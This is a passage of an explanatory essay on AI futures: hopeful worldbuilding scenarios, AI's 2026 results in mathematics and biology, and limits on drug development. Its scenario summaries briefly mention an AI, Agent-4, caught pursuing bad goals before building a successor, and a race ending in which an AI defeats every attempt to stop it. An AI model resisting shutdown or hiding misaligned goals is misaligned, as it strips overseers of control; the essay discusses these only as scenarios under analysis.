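The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, took a different approach in its 2022 contest. Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful and plausible futures, and 144 teams entered. The organisers required every entry to meet these conditions:

- the year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years;
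- technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another;
- the United States, the European Union and China are in an uneasy balance of power;
- India, Africa and South America are becoming major players;
- the world has avoided large wars and other global disasters;
- society is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Entrants in the worldbuilding contest had to explain how their world came about, with a timeline, two stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers of under 250 words to a set of questions. One question was how AGI had stayed safe, which *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) attributes to a global safety project built around a set of "Singularity Principles". A winning entry is no evidence that safe AGI is likely, because the organisers would have rejected any world without it. They told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction.

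The first-place world, "To Light", combines AI-designed life extension with inspections that check new AI systems for dangers before their release. Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* presents these inspections as something AI creators might agree on. "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, has more obvious drawbacks. In Future of Life Institute's description, people develop AGI but keep it from directly affecting the world, and narrower systems do the work. Medicine and therapy improve, but inequality persists, and people separate into media bubbles whose views cannot be reconciled.

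In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, published two scenarios that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote for it. One relies on *tool AI*, meaning AI built for limited tasks under human direction. The other follows *d/acc*, short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many independent groups develop technologies that make society harder to attack or disrupt. Both run to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as "not predictions or endorsements".

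Limiting what AI can do on its own avoids much of the alignment problem, but then somebody has to keep others from building AGI. One of the two authors said in a comment that the experts they interviewed liked tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare.

The scenarios differ most in what their writers try to explain and what they take as given.

| Scenario | Alignment | International agreement | Sharing of benefits |
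|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Argued: readable reasoning exposes bad goals. Assumed: researchers quickly learn to train good ones | Argued: both sides fear war and defeat. Assumed: the two AIs can bind each other | Assumed: governments pay a basic income and foreign aid |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Argued: more time makes success likelier. Assumed: a decade is enough | Argued: how a verified deal could work. Assumed: leaders want one | Argued: a dividend can spread the gains. Assumed: governments keep paying it |
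| Future of Life Institute, all entries | Assumed by rule. Entrants explain it briefly | Peace and a balance of power assumed by rule | Left to entrants |
| Foresight Institute, tool AI | Argued: limited systems are easier to control. Assumed: they bring most of the benefits | Assumed: developers everywhere hold back from AGI | Argued: public funds can own shares in AI and pay dividends. Poverty remains |
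| Foresight Institute, d/acc | Argued: defensive technology limits the damage. Assumed: defence keeps up with attack | Argued: better tools for cooperation help. Assumed: people adopt them | Poorer regions remain more exposed to power cuts |

### The case for writing futures in detail

*AI in 2035*, a hopeful scenario without superintelligence, starts from the maxim that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". People who want to work towards a good future need some idea of what it contains. Entrants in the 2022 contest had to think about daily life in 2045 as well as how to avoid disaster.

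Readers can also check a detailed scenario for mistakes, which they cannot do with a vague promise of "resilience". Lawfare discusses Plan A as an example of "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out how it would work in practice. The reader who asked about a government takeover was able to because Plan A describes particular politicians making particular choices. A commenter on the Foresight scenarios objected that batteries able to store days of electricity are currently far too expensive, and that growing food indoors under artificial light is inefficient.

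A dated forecast can also turn out right or wrong. Kokotajlo's team points to a 2021 scenario in which he got many things wrong but anticipated American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. He worked on the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but readers can check the claim.

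### Six steps at 80%

The main objection is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, since every added event also has to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

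The slowdown ending needs at least six things to go well:

1. The committee votes to slow down.
2. Researchers catch Agent-4 before it builds its successor.
3. They find a training method that produces good goals.
4. Those goals survive in each more capable system, up to superintelligence.
5. America and China avoid war and reach a deal that holds.
6. The people who control the AIs share the benefits and do not seize power.

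Suppose each of the six steps has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Each step is then likely to succeed, but the chance that all six do is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. At 90% each it is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. These probabilities are illustrative, and the team gives no such list.

The 26% is the chance of this particular path, and other paths could also lead to a good future. If the vote had gone the other way, a later warning might still have stopped the project. If people could recover from half of all failures and continue to the next step, each step would go well 90% of the time, and the chance of getting through all of them would rise to 53%. Multiplying the steps also lowers the chance of a gloomy story such as the race ending, which needs its own series of events, including an AI that can defeat every attempt to stop it.

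*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop it. Having ten endings makes a reader less likely to mistake any one of them for the forecast, but each story still has to be convincing on its own.

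## What has AI solved so far that people had not?

By December 2026, AI systems had answered several questions that people had worked on for decades. The clearest results are in mathematics and the study of proteins. Medicine has fewer results, because even a quickly designed drug has to pass slow trials.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

Researchers had tried for about fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, but their programs were rarely accurate enough to replace an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold was much more accurate. It compares a protein with similar ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A neural network uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then works out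 their positions in space. It refines its prediction over several passes and gives each part of the structure a confidence score. DeepMind's researchers designed the network and trained it on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

The main test was CASP, a competition that runs every two years. Its organisers ask for predictions of structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone of a protein was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms. (These figures, from a 2021 paper in *Nature* by John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein.)

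AlphaFold's 200 million predictions vary a lot in quality. When DeepMind used it to predict the structures of nearly all human proteins in 2021, only 58% of the amino acids had positions predicted with confidence. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape to predict. In 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with raw experimental data and found that even some made with very high confidence were wrong in places. They advise biologists to treat a prediction as a useful hypothesis and to keep doing experiments.

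In medicine, AlphaFold has mostly saved time early in projects. Researchers at Oxford combined one of its predictions with their own blurry data to work out the shape of a malaria protein they hoped to use in a vaccine. But researchers can't learn from a protein's shape alone whether it causes a disease, or whether a molecule that sticks to it will be safe to swallow. Answering those questions takes up most of the years between an idea and a treatment.

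### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), but AI systems can now write them too. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out.

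Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers in which people had already solved them, which was useful but not new mathematics. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website listing the problems marks a problem as open when the person who runs the site doesn't know of a solution.

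Epoch AI, a research organisation, put together a more controlled test of 68 open Erdős problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3%) in the official run, which had a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. These low figures help put company announcements in context, since companies usually publicise the problems their systems solve and say less about the others.

One of those announcements did concern a well-known Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model resolved it in May 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a large language model resolved. Much larger claims followed in the autumn.

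### Navier–Stokes

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to say whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed at some point in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so if the equations allow it, they sometimes stop describing fluids. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

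On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the equations can break down. Its system of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then translated it into Lean in 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost of the successful attempt at $6–10 million, at OpenAI's public prices.

OpenAI's researchers guided the agents' work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

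The agents also built on a good deal of human mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the combination breaks down. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid, and they could not make that force smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents took this missing step, and that a rival team had taken a similar one for fluids without friction. The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who also used AI.

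OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours of the rival team's progress, and Buckmaster suspects that it knew more than it has admitted. The company denies having seen the team's work but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, people contributed more to the proof than OpenAI suggests, but the proof would be just as valid.

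Few mathematicians doubt OpenAI's proof, because the Lean code compiles. They disagree more about what it settles. The proof uses an outside force, which the official problem allows, so OpenAI seems to have solved the prize problem as written. But most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can never answer that question, because the breakdown disappears when the force is removed.

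On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown without any outside force. When the Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the two researchers' team had reported checking that the Lean statement matched the real problem, and the researchers had not yet released a set of numerical results that the proof depends on.

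### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one of those problems, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. The model's success rate could be higher, since OpenAI left out results it thought minor, or lower, since some published proofs may be wrong.

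The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. This would cost a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes proof cost. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about prime numbers whose write-up people edited for readability.

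OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The company says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

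Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence that the manuscripts nobody has checked closely are correct. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

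The writing varies in quality, and opinions of it differ. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed those problems itself. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. If the model did pose them, people contributed less to these results than to any other case here.

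### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, this one about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians wanted two proofs, one that the theory is free of contradictions and another that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model supplied only the first.

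Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They do not claim to understand the full proof, which runs to 1,147 pages in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In his view, people lacked expert time more than ability. He guesses that the second proof is still far off, because the AI would have no similar earlier work to build on.

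The most famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis, came on 20 November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a formula, now called the zeta function, whose zeros are connected to the prime numbers. A zero is an input for which the formula equals 0. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on a single vertical line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, if he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. Mathematicians had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking examples could not prove the hypothesis.

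Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a related result in August, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

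Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

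Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
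3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent programs checked every step, working from a plain copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Colleagues at Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the shortened version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

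The proof also confirms one of the best-known claims in OpenAI's October release, that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. That claim follows from the full hypothesis, whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it is sound.

Mathematicians had hoped for an explanation as well as an answer. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and much research already assumed it, so a proof would be valuable mostly for the new ideas it might contain. Alpöge says his code "is full of garbage" and that he doesn't yet fully understand the argument. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account with the help of several AI systems, but it is still incomplete. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist in Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

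### A disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. *The New York Times* reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be partly true. Claude may have added something the group had missed, or it may mostly have repeated what the group told it. Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described, but finding out who made the discovery would require comparing what the group knew beforehand with what Claude added. Until someone makes that comparison publicly, this is weak evidence that AI has solved a biological problem people could not.

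### Drugs in trials

Rentosertib is probably the best-known test of AI in drug design. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The standard drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to block and to propose molecules that would block it. Its chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules before choosing one.

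In 2025, the company published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. About 71% of patients on the placebo and 72% to 83% of those on the drug had side effects or other medical problems, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

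The trial attracted attention for a secondary result, the amount of air patients could breathe out. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on the placebo. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the two groups at about 119 millilitres, with a 95% range from about −11 to 248. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug works, although it may well do so.

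Other drugs have got further with less help from AI. In 2020 the company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19 and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In large trials, it later reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the US drug regulator approved it for that use in 2022. Doctors already knew a lot about the pill's safety, which saved years of work. In December 2025 the drugmaker Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. Chemists had designed it with software that combines physics simulations and machine learning, but its target was well known and a rival already sold a drug that acts on it.

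A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today* compared the clinical trial success rates of AI-discovered molecules with industry averages. In phase 1 trials, which mostly test safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above average. In phase 2 trials, which begin to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about average. The numbers are small, but AI seems to have become better at designing molecules people can tolerate than at choosing ones that work. This fits drugmakers' common objection that a shortage of molecules is not what holds them back.

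### Which cases support the strong claim

The cases differ in how people can check the answer and in whether the system is narrow (built for one kind of task) or general (like the language models behind chatbots).

| Result | System | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Narrow | An experiment for each protein |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | General | Running the Lean code and confirming the problem statement |
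| Riemann hypothesis | General | The same |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | General | The same where a Lean proof exists, and expert reading elsewhere |
| Enzyme system | General | Laboratory tests, and a record of who knew what |
| Rentosertib | Narrow | Years of trials in patients |

General systems have their strongest results where answers are easy to check. A language model can try thousands of flawed arguments before finding one that works, because the proof checker Lean rejects the flawed ones. A drug company can't test thousands of flawed treatments on patients. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, and the same is true of much research on AI alignment. AlphaFold is an exception among the physical cases, because biologists could test a sample of its 200 million structures and use the confidence scores to decide when to trust the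 others.

Williams suggests that skill at the hardest mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as coding. The evidence so far fits that idea, but it also fits a simpler explanation, Amodei's point that the outside world moves slowly. An AI system could have designed an excellent cancer drug in September 2026, and nobody would yet know how good it was.

The Riemann proof best supports the first half of the strong claim, about finding solutions that no group of people could. Generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and Claude supplied steps that its human partner had not mastered. But these results show only that no group of people had found the answers, which is weaker than showing that no group could. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released his own draft proof of the hypothesis on the same day, having worked on it for almost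 twelve years without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that readers have since used AI to help find possible problems in his draft. If he can repair them, one person could have solved the problem alone.

The Navier–Stokes proof supports the strong claim less well, because people had already done much of the groundwork and were close to the answer. AlphaFold did something that no number of biologists could have done in a year, but it is a tool that people direct, so it fits the weak claim better. The drugs fit the weak claim too, and the enzyme result is too disputed to support either claim.

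None of these cases supports the second half of the strong claim, which is about carrying out solutions. The mathematical proofs don't test that half, because a mathematical problem is solved once the proof is right. Baricitinib came closest to a complete solution, since an AI suggested the drug and it helped patients survive, but doctors ran the trials and regulators decided whether to authorize it.

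## Is lack of intelligence what keeps the problems unsolved?

A new drug helps nobody until doctors have tested it, a company has made it and someone has paid for it. If those later steps take most of the time, AI could get much better at research without curing many more patients. In November 2026, Amodei and several drug company heads publicly disagreed about how serious this obstacle is.

### Amodei and the drugmakers

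On 10 November, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors before its stock market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. This was bolder than his 2024 essay, in which he counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI and expected some cancers to persist. It was also bolder than his recent remarks. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In August he called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said most people find it deceptive.

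In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes that August post and also Dave Ricks, the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, who replied to the video. Ricks wrote that such cures would be amazing but were "not likely". He said that the map of biology is still largely blank and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that the slowest part is the trials in which doctors randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison group.

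The most quoted response, from Vertex Pharmaceuticals executive chairman Jeff Leiden, was about a different claim. Leiden was recalling an unnamed technology leader who told him AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. "That's complete BS," Leiden said, as Mint reports, though NDTV presented his words as an answer to Amodei. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that Vertex had used roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug. Leiden still considers AI a useful co-pilot for scientists, according to newmoney's Greek report *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*.

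A common rule of thumb in the industry is that only one in several thousand screened compounds becomes a medicine, so the 10,000 compounds may have contained one or two good drugs, or none. Fifty teams of human chemists might have failed too. The test is also weak evidence about powerful AI, which would run the whole research process and not just search a company's data.

Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic was selling shares, and big drug companies are good at running long trials, a skill that would lose value if trials became short. Vas Narasimhan has ties to both sides, because he runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports his forecast that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about 8. He also hopes that 12% of the drugs entering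 human trials will win approval, up from 8% now. He told the Financial Times that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and far more of computer code and language, so AI models have less to learn from in biology. The 5% must be a guess, since nobody knows how much there is to understand, but many biologists would agree with the comparison.

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target in the body to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) reports that Novartis researchers working on Huntington's disease used AI to design 15 million possible compounds and made roughly 60 of them in the laboratory. But most drugs that fail in trials do fit their locks, and they fail because scientists picked the wrong lock. Others fail because they also affect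 something else in the body. Alex Devereson, a consultant at McKinsey, told the Wall Street Journal that these "off-target" safety problems cause around a quarter of mid- to late-stage failures, and that current AI models predict them poorly.

Choosing the wrong target is partly a failure of intelligence, and a better scientist would presumably do it less often. But intelligence alone may not supply the missing knowledge. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, the biotechnology executive Martin Borch Jensen says AI will get stuck on questions that need data "we can't scale". For example, researchers still have to watch living animals to see how several organs work together in a disease.

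### How much sooner would one drug arrive?

Faster discovery may not help much. Suppose a hypothetical drug programme takes 12 years, with 4 years of early discovery and 8 years of testing and review. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, that part takes 0.4 years and the whole programme takes 8.4, so the drug arrives about 1.4 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, the remaining 8 years would make the programme only 1.5 times as fast.

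| What changes | Discovery | Testing and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery is ten times as fast | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Testing and review take one year | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Narasimhan's forecast is roughly in line with this. According to newmoney's *Novartis*, the company finds that AI could save up to two of the four years before human trials, so the other two years saved in his forecast would have to come from later stages. Getting close to a tenfold speed-up requires shortening both the period before human trials and the later stages.

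Amodei anticipated this objection in his 2024 essay. He wrote that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect a small benefit. He therefore expects trials of very effective drugs to take only about a year, and cited the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He added that researchers could run a great many programmes at once.

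The statistics support him on the size of trials. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d<sup>2</sup> patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a very strong one with d = 1 needs 16. But a small trial can miss rare harms. However well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

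The Covid vaccines support Amodei less clearly. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, showed a clear difference between the groups within months because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccine worked very well. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's would have to wait for people to develop the disease, unless researchers found an early sign they could trust. Governments had also ordered doses before the results came in, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. This gives Amodei some support, since it shows that institutions can move much faster when they want to, but the speed came from an emergency as much as from a good vaccine.

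### More drugs or faster drugs?

Running many programmes at once produces more drugs but doesn't shorten the time each one takes. If laboratories start ten times as many programmes a year but each still takes 8.4 years, the first decade of powerful AI would include less than two years of results from the larger effort. Any earlier cures would have to come from drugs that scientists are already working on or from unusually short trials.

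Ten times as many programmes would also need ten times as many trial patients, unless the trials shrink. At the present 8% success rate, 1,000 drugs entering human trials would yield about 80 approvals, and investors or other funders would have to cover the 920 failures too. The extra drugs might also be similar to each other. Bruce Booth, an investor in drug companies, counts more than 100 programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse.

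Amodei and the drugmakers agree that limits outside AI itself will slow its benefits. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that "the physical world and limits on human institutions" would hold back the benefits most, as quoted in Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). They disagree about how quickly a very capable AI could get around those limits. According to ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, an Israeli report, Narasimhan thinks trials could shrink dramatically only if regulators became convinced that people can reliably predict how a drug will behave in the body. He expects testing in animals and then people to remain necessary for now. An AI could help convince regulators by making predictions that later trials confirm, but those trials would take years.

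### Drugs that don't pay

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit cancer treatment more than a lack of intelligence does. Some drugs, for example, would work but never reach patients because no company can make money from them. For any hard problem, Javorsky first asks, "is this bottlenecked by insufficient intelligence?" If it isn't, she looks for the real obstacle. If it is, she asks whether existing AI could solve it.

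Two of her examples appear in *F Cancer*, a blog post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. One is a new antibiotic, which doctors should use sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. The company that develops it therefore sells very little. The other is tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to produce and had little time left on its patent. Rivals can sell cheap copies once a patent runs out, so further studies were hard to justify financially.

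The antibiotics example is strong because an AI could design an excellent antibiotic in an afternoon and the company's sales would still be too small to cover the cost of development. AI might lower that cost enough, but the trials would still be expensive. A partial remedy already exists, and it didn't require superintelligence. Since 2022, the health service in England has paid a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, regardless of how many doses doctors use.

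Tanespimycin is a more mixed case. The drug was difficult to produce, which is a chemistry problem of the sort AI might solve, and shorter trials would have left more time on the patent. Nobody can be sure the drug would have succeeded, since most promising cancer drugs fail.

In *How AI Can, and Can’t, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky calls American healthcare a Moloch problem, after Alexander's essay, because everyone involved can see the system failing but nobody can change course alone. She thinks the crisis creates a rare chance to rebuild the system, and that AI tools could help by cutting paperwork and aligning incentives. Unlike Alexander, who would hand institutions over to a Gardener, she wants people to use the tools to repair their institutions themselves.

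Marcus agrees with most of this, and writes that even perfect AI "would only be part of the battle". But he thinks Javorsky underestimates how much the right algorithm matters and how far away it is. He cites Ricks's remark in a podcast interview, also covered by Fortune (2026), that language models are not especially good at biology or chemistry because they learn from human language. Marcus thinks beating cancer requires both changes to how companies develop and test drugs and a deeper kind of AI that can reason about biology.

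Marcus calls Amodei's forecast of doubled lifespans deluded, but both men think much better AI would matter a great deal for medicine. They disagree about whether anyone is close to building it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 weaken the general suspicion that language models can't reason deeply, but they leave open whether the same methods will work on cells.

### AI as normal technology

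Drugs need longer tests than most products, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect delays almost everywhere. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people should treat it as a powerful tool whose effects depend on how people use it, not as a new species.

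"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from an invention to its benefits into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better AI model directly improves only the first. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks, according to a 2025 guide in the newsletter of the same name.

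They also distinguish making a product available from people actually using it. OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to a huge audience. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. (OpenAI then began choosing the model automatically, and use rose sharply. Some of these delays are evidently easy to remove.)

The guide adds a reason why AI may help less than people expect, even where they use it. Earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up. Regulation or some other outside constraint often slows the remaining parts, so AI tends to improve steps that were not causing the delay.

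One critic objects in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that this argument jumps from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. A gradual start doesn't show that what follows will be familiar. This is a fair objection to the label "normal technology". AI also differs from electricity in that factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganise their buildings around electric motors, whereas a capable AI could help plan its own adoption. That might shorten the time people need to learn, but the AI could not give itself legal permission to act.

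Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, and conceded only in a footnote that this was where they were most likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan put the exception in the opening summary of *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

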